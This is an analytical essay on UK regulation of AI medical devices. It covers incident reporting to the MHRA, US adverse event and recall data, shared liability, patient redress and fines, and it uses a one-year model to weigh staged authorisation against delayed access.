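Unequal performance is the hardest of these problems to report, because there may be no event recognisable as a fault. Suppose a skin cancer model finds 70% of cancers in an ethnic group that makes up 5% of patients, and 90% in everyone else. Among 1,000 patients with cancer, it would miss 15 of the 50 in that group and 95 of the other 950. If clinicians reported one missed cancer in ten, the MHRA would receive 11 reports, only one or two of them about the smaller group. The duty to report a rising trend would not reveal the gap either, because a device that performed unequally from the start would show no rise. To find it, the manufacturer would have to compare results between ethnic groups, using ethnicity records that are often incomplete.

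### Why so few reports about AI reach the MHRA

When the MHRA urged GPs in 2025 to report problems with AI note-taking tools, a search of its database found no adverse incident reports about them. It has received a few since. Data given to the *Health Service Journal*, summarised by Patient Safety Learning (2026), show that it received five Yellow Card reports about such tools in the 12 months to the beginning of May 2026. These were about incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patient consent.

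Five reports is very few for tools already in wide use in general practice. If the tools drafted a million notes that year and one in 1,000 contained a serious error, there were 1,000 serious errors, and the five reports covered at most 0.5% of them. Both figures are assumptions, but even with a tenth as many errors, the reports would be a poor guide to safety.

The Yellow Card website is part of the explanation. When the journal looked up 23 suppliers of these tools there, it found only three. The MHRA said people could use a separate form for the other 20, then added them to the site. Hugh Harvey, founder of the consultancy Hardian Health, blamed a lack of awareness and the effort of reporting. Many clinicians don't know that the scheme covers AI devices, according to Browne Jacobson's summary of the Commission's call for evidence. Respondents also complained that reporting was inconsistent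 between settings, and many supported a single central system.

The government has accepted the Commission's recommendation to improve the Yellow Card scheme. A report button inside the software would remove much of the effort of reporting, because it could fill in the product name, version number and time, leaving the clinician to describe what went wrong. The report would need to go to the MHRA and the hospital as well as the manufacturer, since a manufacturer that received it alone could decide it was not serious enough to pass on. Reports would also have to leave out patients' details unless they were needed.

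A better form won't help if clinicians are afraid to use it. A doctor who reports a wrong summary after signing it also admits failing to check it. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) addresses this problem in its own work by investigating risks to patients without assigning blame. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) calls for easy ways to raise concerns and announces an investigation into note-taking tools in hospitals. Its investigators can interview staff about errors that nobody reported, so they may learn more about these tools than they could from five Yellow Cards.

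### What the Commission asks of hospitals

The Commission's proposals for hospitals rely mainly on contracts with manufacturers, which would also record both parties' regulatory commitments, according to HTN. A hospital might promise, for example, to report faults within a certain time. The proposals offer individual clinicians only encouragement and practical help. MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) says the proposals could clarify professionals' responsibilities and make it easier to give feedback.

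Neither account nor the Commission's press release mentions a new legal duty on hospitals to report AI incidents to the MHRA. The fines HTN describes are for manufacturers. The published descriptions therefore don't support reading "shared responsibility" as a reporting law for hospitals. The implementation roadmap, due by spring 2027, may include more detail on what providers will have to do.

A contractual duty is weaker in some respects than a duty set by law. Only the parties can normally enforce it, and a manufacturer has little reason to sue a customer for reporting too few faults. Terms may also differ between hospitals, and a small general practice has almost no power to negotiate them. NHS England could reduce these differences by writing standard reporting terms into its national purchasing agreements. But the NHS can change contracts without waiting for Parliament, and can adapt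 them to the device. The contract for a tool that drafts letters might require only a monthly summary of corrections, while the contract for one that recommends drug doses could require a call the same day.

US law already imposes the kind of duty missing from these accounts. Hospitals must report a death linked to a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Even so, manufacturers submit the great majority of reports in the FDA's database. A legal duty does little if staff don't realise that software contributed to an injury, or if nobody checks whether they reported it. A British duty limited to deaths and serious injuries involving devices on the staged route would be easier to enforce, because the MHRA would already be in regular contact with the hospitals using them.

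### What American reports and recalls show

There is much more evidence from the US than from Britain, because the FDA publishes the reports it receives in a searchable database called MAUDE. *More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm and 66% described a hazard that could have caused it. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of events.

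About 7% of the events stemmed from how people had used a device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as events caused by the device itself. This may mean that misuse is especially dangerous, or that people seldom report their own mistakes unless someone gets hurt. Near misses also seem to be underreported. They made up 4% of the reports, a quarter of the share that described harm, but are probably much more common than injuries in practice. The reports are several years old and predate the spread of generative AI in clinics.

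Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports about AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. Most of the reports concerned just two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Both perform large numbers of tests, and users can easily notice a wrong glucose reading, so the number of reports doesn't show that these two are the most dangerous. They concluded that the database holding these reports is not adequate for judging the safety of AI devices. Reports often lack important information, and the categories suit broken parts better than problems that arise when a model is used on patients unlike those in its training data.

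Recalls provide firmer evidence of a fault, because the company has accepted that something needs correcting. In the United States a recall can be a software update, so a recalled product may still be on the market. Lee and colleagues (2025), writing in *JAMA Health Forum*, found 182 recalls among the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The recalls affected 60 devices, or about 6%. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and about 43% of all recalls came within a year of authorisation.

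The timing supports the Commission's case for close supervision when a device first enters use. The researchers also found that most of the recalled devices had reached the market with no reported test of their performance on patients (clinical validation). This is consistent with weak testing leading to recalls but doesn't prove it. Widely used products from large companies also attract more scrutiny, so a low recall count can mean that a device is safe or that few people have examined it.

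### Whether the device caused the injury

A Reuters investigation in February 2026, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts*, shows that a count of reports can leave it unclear whether AI caused the harm. Its main example was TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Before the manufacturer added AI to the system in 2021, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and Reuters counted at least ten injured patients between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who had strokes sued, alleging that TruDi had misled their surgeons. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injury.

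The increase from eight reports to 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not measure risk. If surgeons had used the system 12.5 times as often in the later period, the number of reports per operation would be the same. Lawsuits and press coverage also encourage people to report events they would not have reported before. But many injuries never reach the database, so the true number could be higher than ten. Sinus surgery also carries a small risk of serious injury without any software, because the surgeon works close to the brain and major arteries.

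To judge the AI's role in one of these operations, an investigator would need to know where the screen showed the instrument, where it really was, and whether the surgeon relied on the screen. A brief report rarely contains any of this. The system's log might, if the hospital or manufacturer kept it. To judge the AI's effect overall, researchers would have to compare injury rates in similar operations with and without it, so they would need to know how many operations there were in total as well as how many went wrong.

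Even if British reports improved, they would have the same limits. A Yellow Card is most useful as a warning of a possible problem. A cluster of similar reports can lead the MHRA to ask for logs and test the device. But a lack of reports is very weak evidence of safety, as the figures on note-taking tools show.

### Dividing responsibility by control

Respondents to the Commission's call for evidence broadly agreed that responsibility should be shared but disagreed about liability, the legal obligation to compensate for harm. According to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), some placed liability on the professional using the system, others on the provider that deployed it, and others on the manufacturer. One industry organisation proposed dividing responsibility according to "who controls what", and the Commission's shared-responsibility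 model follows a similar logic.

For the chest X-ray software, a contract based on control might look like this:

| What could go wrong | Who can best prevent it | What the contract could require |
|---|---|---|
| A new version misses more cancers | Manufacturer | Notice of updates, test results, a way to restore the old version |
| The hospital changes its scanners | Hospital | Warning to the manufacturer, a check on sample images |
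| Low-priority X-rays wait too long | Hospital | A maximum wait and enough staff to meet it |
| Several hospitals see the same fault | Manufacturer | Prompt warning to every customer |
| A radiologist misreads an image | Radiologist and hospital | Time to read it, training, access to a second opinion |

Many failures would involve more than one row of the table. Suppose an update wrongly ranks a cancer as low priority, and the hospital, short of staff, lets the image wait three weeks instead of its promised maximum of five days. The manufacturer caused the wrong ranking, but the maximum wait existed to limit the damage from such errors. If both were at fault and together caused the same injury, English law would normally let the patient claim the full amount from either. The manufacturer and hospital could then dispute how much each owes, and a clear contract would help them settle this sooner.

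The main worry about this model is that responsibility will fall on frontline staff, who handle the decision last and are the easiest to identify. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, Cambridge University's AI programme, warns that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already made. A radiologist with 200 images to read in a queue ordered by the software cannot check every ranking. The contract could still state that "a clinician reviews all outputs", which would give the manufacturer a defence without making any patient safer.

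The Commission replies that clearer contracts would relieve staff of duties that belong to the company or the hospital. This could work for tasks such as monitoring performance and tracking versions, which individual clinicians should never have had to do. But clinicians are not parties to these contracts, and a hospital could sign one that promises more checking than its staff have time for. It would help if the clinicians who will use a device took part in the negotiations, and if contracts had to include an estimate of the time each human check takes.

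A patient harmed by negligent NHS hospital care usually sues the trust, which answers for its employees and belongs to a state-run compensation scheme. GPs in England have had similar state cover for NHS work since 2019. These arrangements limit the financial burden on staff, but a doctor may still face a disciplinary investigation, the stress of giving evidence and the knowledge of having harmed a patient, none of which a contract with a software company can remove.

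### How a harmed patient could get redress

HTN reports that the Commission wants the Department of Health and Social Care to bring healthcare organisations together so that patients can get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. The government has committed to improving routes to redress with partners across the health system, according to *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026). Neither the recommendation nor the commitment creates a new right to compensation.

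The reference to a reasonable standard of care matters because it resembles the existing legal test for negligence. Software working within its stated error rate may miss a patient's cancer even though the manufacturer described the product honestly, the hospital used it correctly, and the radiologist had no reason to look at the image sooner. Everyone involved may then have provided reasonable care, so the patient could be seriously harmed and have no claim.

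Proving what caused the harm can be just as hard when someone was plainly at fault. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had wrongly treated a cancerous lump as harmless, and the delay reduced the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the claim by three to two. The patient had been unlikely to survive ten years even with prompt treatment, so he could not show that the delay had made the difference, and English law did not compensate him for a lost chance. A patient whose X-ray waited too long in a queue ordered by software could face the same obstacle.

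The Consumer Protection Act 1987 offers another route to compensation, since a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But it is unclear whether the Act covers software that a company supplies online without any physical product. Manufacturers can also argue that the defect was absent when they supplied the product, and it is unclear how this defence applies to a device that they have updated several times since. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, is reviewing this area.

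Browne Jacobson reports that between 77% and 88% of each group in the call for evidence thought the legal framework insufficient or saw significant gaps in it. The firm also wrote in September 2026 that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, was due to publish a statement shortly on liability for harm caused by AI. Such a statement explains how existing law probably applies. Judges often take it seriously but do not have to follow it, and the taskforce cannot create new rights for patients.

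A no-fault scheme would help patients whom negligence law leaves out. The UK's scheme for vaccines pays a fixed sum to people severely disabled by a vaccine, regardless of who was to blame. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, recommended in 2024 that the government compensate patients harmed by pelvic mesh and the epilepsy drug valproate without making them go to court. For AI devices, a levy on manufacturers could fund such payments. Someone would still have to decide whether the device had caused the harm, and it would be hard to justify compensating patients for every cancer missed by software but for none missed by a radiologist.

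Patients also want things other than money. According to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, the MHRA commissioned online workshops with 26 people from underserved groups, including young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability. They cared more about who would answer for harm than about technical explanations of how an AI system works. The group was too small to represent the public, but hospitals could act on its priorities. A hospital could give each patient a named contact, an account of what happened and the software's role in it, and a description of what has since changed. Hospitals in England already have a legal duty to be open with patients after serious harm, so for much of this they would only need to find out and say whether AI was involved.

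### A public safety record for each device

According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the Commission wants each AI device to have a searchable safety record, building on tools such as the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles for medicines. Hospitals could then check a product's history before buying it, and patients could find out whether others had reported the same problem.

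However, raw counts could easily mislead them. Suppose device A has 40 reports from 2 million scans and device B has four from 20,000. Device A appears ten times worse, but it has 20 reports per million scans and device B has 200. Even these rates would not show which device is safer, because the hospitals using device B might report problems more consistently. A fair record would show how widely each device is used, which version each report concerns, and whether an investigation has confirmed a fault, ruled one out or not yet finished.

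Publication could also affect how much people report. Manufacturers might discourage hospitals from sending reports that competitors could quote, while clinicians might send more if they saw that the MHRA had acted on earlier ones. The MHRA could encourage clinicians to report by publishing the outcome of each investigation and making clear that a hospital with many reports may simply be good at noticing problems.

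### What fines could add

The MHRA can already order a manufacturer to comply with the rules, suspend supply of a device or require a recall. Breaking device law can also be a crime, but prosecution is slow and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which makes it a poor remedy for a late report. The Commission therefore recommended stronger enforcement powers, including financial penalties for manufacturers that fail to meet legal requirements. The published accounts give no amounts. The government has accepted the recommendation, but no new fines are in force.

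Fines should apply to late or concealed reports, not to the number of incidents that a company discloses. Otherwise the most honest manufacturers would pay the most. The size of the fine also has to reflect the chance of being caught. Suppose a company would lose £5 million in sales by disclosing a fault, and there is a 20% chance that the MHRA would discover it if the company kept quiet. On discovery, the company would lose the £5 million anyway and pay the fine *F* as well. Concealment stops being profitable when:

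0.2 × (£5 million + *F*) > £5 million

The fine would have to exceed £20 million, which could bankrupt a small company. If better reporting by hospitals raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over £5 million would be enough.

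## Earlier access against the risk of harm

The argument for staged authorisation and continuous monitoring rests on five claims:

1. Tests before approval cannot settle how a device will perform in ordinary care.
2. Delay harms patients whom the device would have helped.
3. Supervised use yields the missing evidence.
4. If the device does harm, someone will see it early.
5. The regulator will then withdraw permission.

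If the claims about testing and delay are true, there is a reason to let patients use a device before the evidence is complete. Early use is reasonably safe only if the claims about evidence, detection and withdrawal are also true.

### What tests before approval leave open

A study of breast screening in the NHS shows how results from archived images can mislead. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography software on images from 115,973 women who attended five NHS screening services in 2015 and 2016. Several of the researchers work for Google. They counted the cancers found over 39 months. The software flagged 54% of the women with cancer and the first human reader flagged 44%, with about the same specificity.

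In 2023 the team ran the software silently at 12 London sites of two screening services. It would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, two to three times as many as the first reader recalled. The software still separated women with and without cancer as well as before, but the images had changed since 2016, which made the old threshold too sensitive. The team reset it after about two weeks.

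A sceptic could answer that more careful testing would have caught this. In the archive, the software had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one newer scanner, compared with 6.3% on an older model from the same maker. Researchers can also test how doctors work with AI without involving patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Manufacturers could run such trials before approval, but a staged route might give them an excuse not to.

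The London team could not have learned from the archive how large the problem would be at their sites, and written cases show little about a busy clinic. Some live data will therefore always be necessary. But the objection is a good argument for a demanding entry test, because patients should not be put at risk to discover something that could have been found in an archive.

### What waiting costs

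The best evidence that delay can matter comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

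| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which also found that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial aimed to rule out a 20% increase, and narrowly did so.

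The trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, but its interval cancer results were not published until January 2026 because these cancers take years to appear. A health service that waited for those results went three years without the software. If the Swedish rates applied, it would have found about 1,400 fewer cancers per million women screened than with it. Some of those cancers might never have made anyone ill. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

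This example makes the case for speed look stronger than it usually is, because few AI devices have been tested in such a trial, and delaying a useless device does patients no harm. Regulation is also only one cause of delay. At the time of the London study, the NHS screening programme required two human readers and its computer system could not automatically record results from AI, so earlier authorisation would not have brought the software into routine screening.

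A staged route could still help here, because a few hospitals could find and fix such obstacles while the evidence accumulated. Patients waiting for NHS care may also turn to other kinds of AI. In a survey reported by King's Health Partners (2026), a quarter of people who had used AI instead of seeing a GP said they did so because NHS waits were too long. For them, the alternative to a supervised device may be a general chatbot that no regulator has assessed for medical use.

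### Whether supervised use yields the missing evidence

The London team found the threshold problem by running the software silently, without exposing any woman to its errors. If silent running can find such problems, it is fair to ask why an unproven device should affect anyone's care.

Silent running does not test how the software affects staff and patients. The software typically finished reading a mammogram 18 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading came about two days after it, but a silent study cannot show whether women would get their results sooner. In a simulation on the archived images, replacing the second reader with software cut total reading time by 32% but required 60% more readings to settle disagreements. Only live use can show whether radiologists would handle those extra cases carefully or start deferring to the software.

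Live use also has to cover enough patients to provide reliable evidence. The 9,266 women in the London study had 73 cancers, too few to compare the software reliably with human readers.

Supervision protects patients less than it sounds. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and one trial in which faulty advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. A supervisor who accepts a wrong answer lets the error reach the patient and leaves no record of it. The best design is probably silent running followed by limited live use, in which a second clinician reads a sample of cases without seeing the software's answer.

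### Whether anyone would see the harm in time

How quickly harm is detected depends on the type of error. The London team noticed the excess recalls within about two weeks, but the archive study needed 39 months of follow-up to count missed cancers. Kelly and colleagues also saw large swings from week to week, which make a gradual decline hard to detect when cancer is rare. One clinic could take years to confirm a modest fall in sensitivity, as the earlier calculations showed.

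Another gap affects CE-marked devices. According to ABHI (2026), the trade association for British health technology companies, the EU and the UK have no effective formal mechanism for systematically sharing data on devices in use. The MHRA may therefore learn late, or only from the manufacturer, about a pattern of problems that first appears in German hospitals.

Staged devices should be easier to monitor than others, because the MHRA would know which hospitals had them and could make second readings a condition of use. This is a good safeguard for the few devices on the staged route, but the many already in general use would instead depend on the Commission's wider proposals for monitoring.

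### Whether permission would end

Some provisional schemes have let products continue for years without a final decision, and withdrawal can become harder once hospitals depend on a product. Suppose a screening service uses software that cuts its reading workload by 44%, as in Sweden, and lets staffing fall to match. Returning to two human readers per scan would increase the reduced workload by almost 80%. Managers would then have a strong reason to argue for keeping the software, even if later evidence was unfavourable.

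Staging limits how many hospitals reach that point. The MHRA could also require them to keep enough staff to revert, although they would then give up much of the saving during the trial period. The agency can already suspend a device, and the Commission wants it to have stronger powers. An expiry date, like the one on German app listings, would be more dependable than either, but the government has not committed to one.

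### A one-year model

A simple model can compare the harm from delaying a new tool with the harm from using it. Suppose the tool could be used on a million patients a year, at a steady rate. It either prevents 1 serious harm per 1,000 patients or causes 3 per 1,000, and nobody knows which at the start.

One option is to release the tool to everyone at once. If it is beneficial, it averts 1,000 harms over the year. If it is harmful, the regulator discovers this after six months and withdraws it, by which time it has caused 1,500. The other option is to limit it to 5% of patients for six months, then either release it fully or withdraw it. A beneficial tool averts 25 harms in the first half of the year and 500 in the second, and a harmful one causes 75 before withdrawal. With a 20% chance that the tool is harmful, the average number of harms averted is:

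Immediate full use: 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,500 = 500

Limited use first: 0.8 × 525 − 0.2 × 75 = 405

| Chance that the tool is harmful | Immediate full use | Limited use first | Immediate full use, if monitoring misses half of harmful tools | Limited use first, if monitoring misses half of harmful tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 405 | 350 | 255 |
| 25% | 375 | 375 | 188 | 188 |
| 30% | 250 | 345 | 25 | 120 |

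Immediate release is better below 25% and limited use is better above it. The two options differ only in how they treat the other 95% of patients during the first six months. For each of those patients, the tool is a good bet only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. If *b* is the rate of harm averted by a beneficial tool and *h* the rate caused by a harmful one, the options are equal when the chance of harm is:

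*b* ÷ (*b* + *h*) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%

Changing the 5% to 10%, or the six months to three, would alter the size of the difference but not this threshold.

At a 30% chance of harm, limited use causes an average of 5 more harms in the first six months than refusing the tool, because the tool is then expected to do each patient who receives it more harm than good. But limited use also lets the regulator learn whether to release the tool, which averts an average of 350 harms in the second half of the year.

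If monitoring misses a harmful tool half the time, both options avert fewer harms on average: 150 fewer at a 20% chance of harm and 225 fewer at 30%. Under either option, a harmful tool that escapes detection is in full use for the second half of the year and causes 1,500 more harms. Poor monitoring therefore worsens both options equally and doesn't change which is better.

### Assumptions that can reverse the result

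The model assumes that the tool helps or harms at a constant rate, that harms caused and averted matter equally, and that withdrawal is immediate and free. It ignores everything after the first year, and the regulator never withdraws a beneficial tool by mistake. Above all, it assumes that both routes detect harm equally well. Several plausible changes would alter the comparison at a 20% chance of harm:

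| Change to the model | Immediate full use | Limited use first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 405 |
| Monitoring misses half of harmful tools, but only in full use | 350 | 405 |
| Monitoring misses half of harmful tools, but only in limited use | 500 | 255 |
| Withdrawing a harmful tool from full use takes three months longer | 350 | 405 |
| Full use reveals a harmful tool after one month | 750 | 405 |
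| The decision after limited use takes a year instead of six months | 500 | 10 |

Limited use is not necessarily worse at detecting harm. If 5 in 1,000 patients came to serious harm without the tool, about 100 of the 25,000 patients in limited use would come to serious harm with a beneficial tool and about 200 with a harmful one. Chance would rarely hide that difference, provided that hospitals recorded the harms promptly and had similar patients for comparison.

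Full use would reach 25,000 patients in about nine days, so it could in principle reveal a quick and obvious harm much sooner. But hospitals across the country would have to record outcomes as carefully as a few supervised ones. The small number of Yellow Cards about note-taking tools suggests that they would not.

If the tool stayed at 5% of patients for the whole year, as in the last row of the table, almost all the benefit would be lost. A regulator with too few staff to complete its reviews on time could cause more harm by delaying access than its caution prevented.

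Nobody knows the chance that a typical new device is harmful. American recalls and German delistings are poor guides, because a recalled device may still do more good than harm, and BfArM removed apps for lack of proven benefit. The chance also depends on the evidence available at entry. If a device has succeeded in a large randomised trial, in a setting like the hospitals that will use it, its chance of being harmful may be well below the threshold. A limited stage would then harm patients more than it protected them. Staged authorisation makes most sense for devices that are promising but still carry a considerable risk of harm, so requiring it for every new model would be a mistake.

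### What the public would trade

The choice also depends on how people weigh harm a device causes against harm it could have prevented. The Health Foundation and Ipsos put related questions to 78 members of the public from Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. In three workshops in March and April 2026, the participants heard from experts, discussed real uses of AI and considered what regulators should prioritise.

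They would give up speed for accuracy. According to Ipsos, they valued faster care for reducing waits, but saw this as a secondary benefit that should come only once accuracy and oversight were assured. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They accepted lighter requirements for administrative tasks, provided every use still had robust oversight. They also wanted regulators to be able to intervene after release.

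These findings show the order of participants' priorities but not how much more weight they gave one than another. In the model, counting each harm caused as twice as bad as a harm averted would lower the threshold from 25% to about 14%. At a 20% chance of harm, limited use would then be better, with a weighted score of 390 against 200 for immediate release. People with the participants' priorities might therefore reasonably choose staging even when immediate release would avert more harm in total.

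Participants also held that AI should not lead to worse care for any group, and an average can hide a breach of that condition. Suppose a tool averts 1.2 harms per 1,000 among 95% of patients and causes 2.8 per 1,000 among the other 5%. Over a million patients, it would avert 1,000 harms on balance and so count as beneficial under the model, but it would fail the participants' standard because it would cause 140 harms in the smaller group.

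The 26 people from underserved groups who took part in smaller workshops reached similar conclusions. The UK government summary of the Commission's evidence records that their acceptance of AI depended on how serious an error would be, whether anyone could detect and correct it, and who would suffer. Young people worried about "shortcuts" in a health service under pressure. People with a learning disability set the strictest standard for high-stakes decisions. Unpaid carers wanted clear benchmarks and a way to stop a failing system, but disagreed about how much speed to give up for reassurance.

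Neither group was large enough to represent the country, but polling suggests similar views. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) surveyed 8,000 members of the public and 2,000 NHS staff. When presented with trade-offs, the public consistently put safety, human oversight and regulation ahead of speed or convenience, according to Clinical Services Journal. These answers were hypothetical, however, and a patient with a serious disease and no good treatment might accept a risk that a healthy respondent would refuse.

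### Where industry, clinicians and safety bodies stand

Industry wants faster market entry and firmer action against companies that don't follow the rules. In its February response to the Commission, ABHI argued that the existing law is sufficient for now and that the main problems are ambiguity, delay and inconsistent application. It asked for change control plans and a "graduated pathway" from the AI Airlock to authorisation. It also complained that weak enforcement for self-certified products puts responsible companies at a commercial disadvantage.

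Both ABHI and the Commission want monitoring to depend on risk, but ABHI also argues that locked algorithms carry risks comparable to those of traditional software, so existing surveillance may be enough for them. The London mammography study is evidence against that as a general rule. The software was a fixed version, yet its recall rate was far above target on newer images. A monitoring rule based on whether a model is locked would have missed this problem.

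Clinical bodies have mostly welcomed the Commission's report. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said gaps in regulation had kept AI from fulfilling its potential, and that good monitoring would give doctors confidence to use it. Tim Mitchell, chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, praised the report's balance between the benefits and risks of AI. Both statements appear in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. Some clinicians' representatives are less satisfied, particularly with what the report omits about liability.

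The safety body HSSIB accepts the case for AI and welcomed the report, but insisted that safety remain at the centre of adoption. Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, gave note-taking tools as an example of technology that is spreading before anyone fully understands its effects on safety. She also welcomed a recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people use a device. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said that the public's openness to AI depends entirely on trust, and that the real test is the NHS's capacity to implement and monitor the technology.

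Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, shares its view that a single approval is not enough for AI. The Cambridge programme he leads, ai@cam, calls the choice between regulating AI and innovating with it a "false dichotomy". It argues that much of the hoped-for innovation depends on trustworthy institutions to evaluate and deploy AI. This is persuasive for the health system as a whole, since hospitals and patients will avoid tools they do not trust. But a regulator still has to weigh earlier access against the risk of harm when deciding how many patients should receive a particular device in its first months.

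### Industry influence and the MHRA's capacity

Outright critics of the Commission are hard to find, partly because many likely critics took part in its work. ABHI contributed to the technology working group, and the Health Foundation was the research partner. In *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*, the Royal College of Radiologists said it was proud to have supported the report through its involvement. Newton's Tree, whose chief executive called the emphasis on continuous monitoring "exactly right", sells a monitoring service. Support from these organisations is informed but not independent.

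Concern about industry influence is reasonable. The MHRA's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, the launch announcement of September 2025, said that experts from Google and Microsoft would advise on speeding up access. Faster adoption was an aim of the Commission from the start, as the announcement's title suggests. Before the Commission had written any recommendations, the MHRA's chief executive promised in the same announcement to act on them. The MHRA's list of organisations in the working groups gives only each member's primary affiliation, so it would not show a paid advisory role elsewhere.

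There are some safeguards against industry influence. The MHRA published the Commission's final report with an annex of declared interests, and the recommendations include fines and closer monitoring, which would impose costs on manufacturers. ABHI had asked for a graduated pathway and advance approval of changes, and the Commission recommended similar measures. This overlap does not show that industry shaped the result, because clinicians had also called for quicker access. A stronger safeguard would be to keep companies with a stake in staged authorisation from setting its entry standards or pass marks.

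The MHRA's capacity may matter more than anyone's influence over the Commission. The Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that advises the government on new technology, recommended that the agency be "specifically resourced with a long-term funding commitment" for regulating AI devices. The government accepted this only in principle, according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). ABHI also says the agency needs more leadership, staff and expertise. Staged authorisation would add work, because the MHRA or an Approved Body would have to judge each device at entry, read the evidence as it arrived and decide on time whether to widen or end the device's use.
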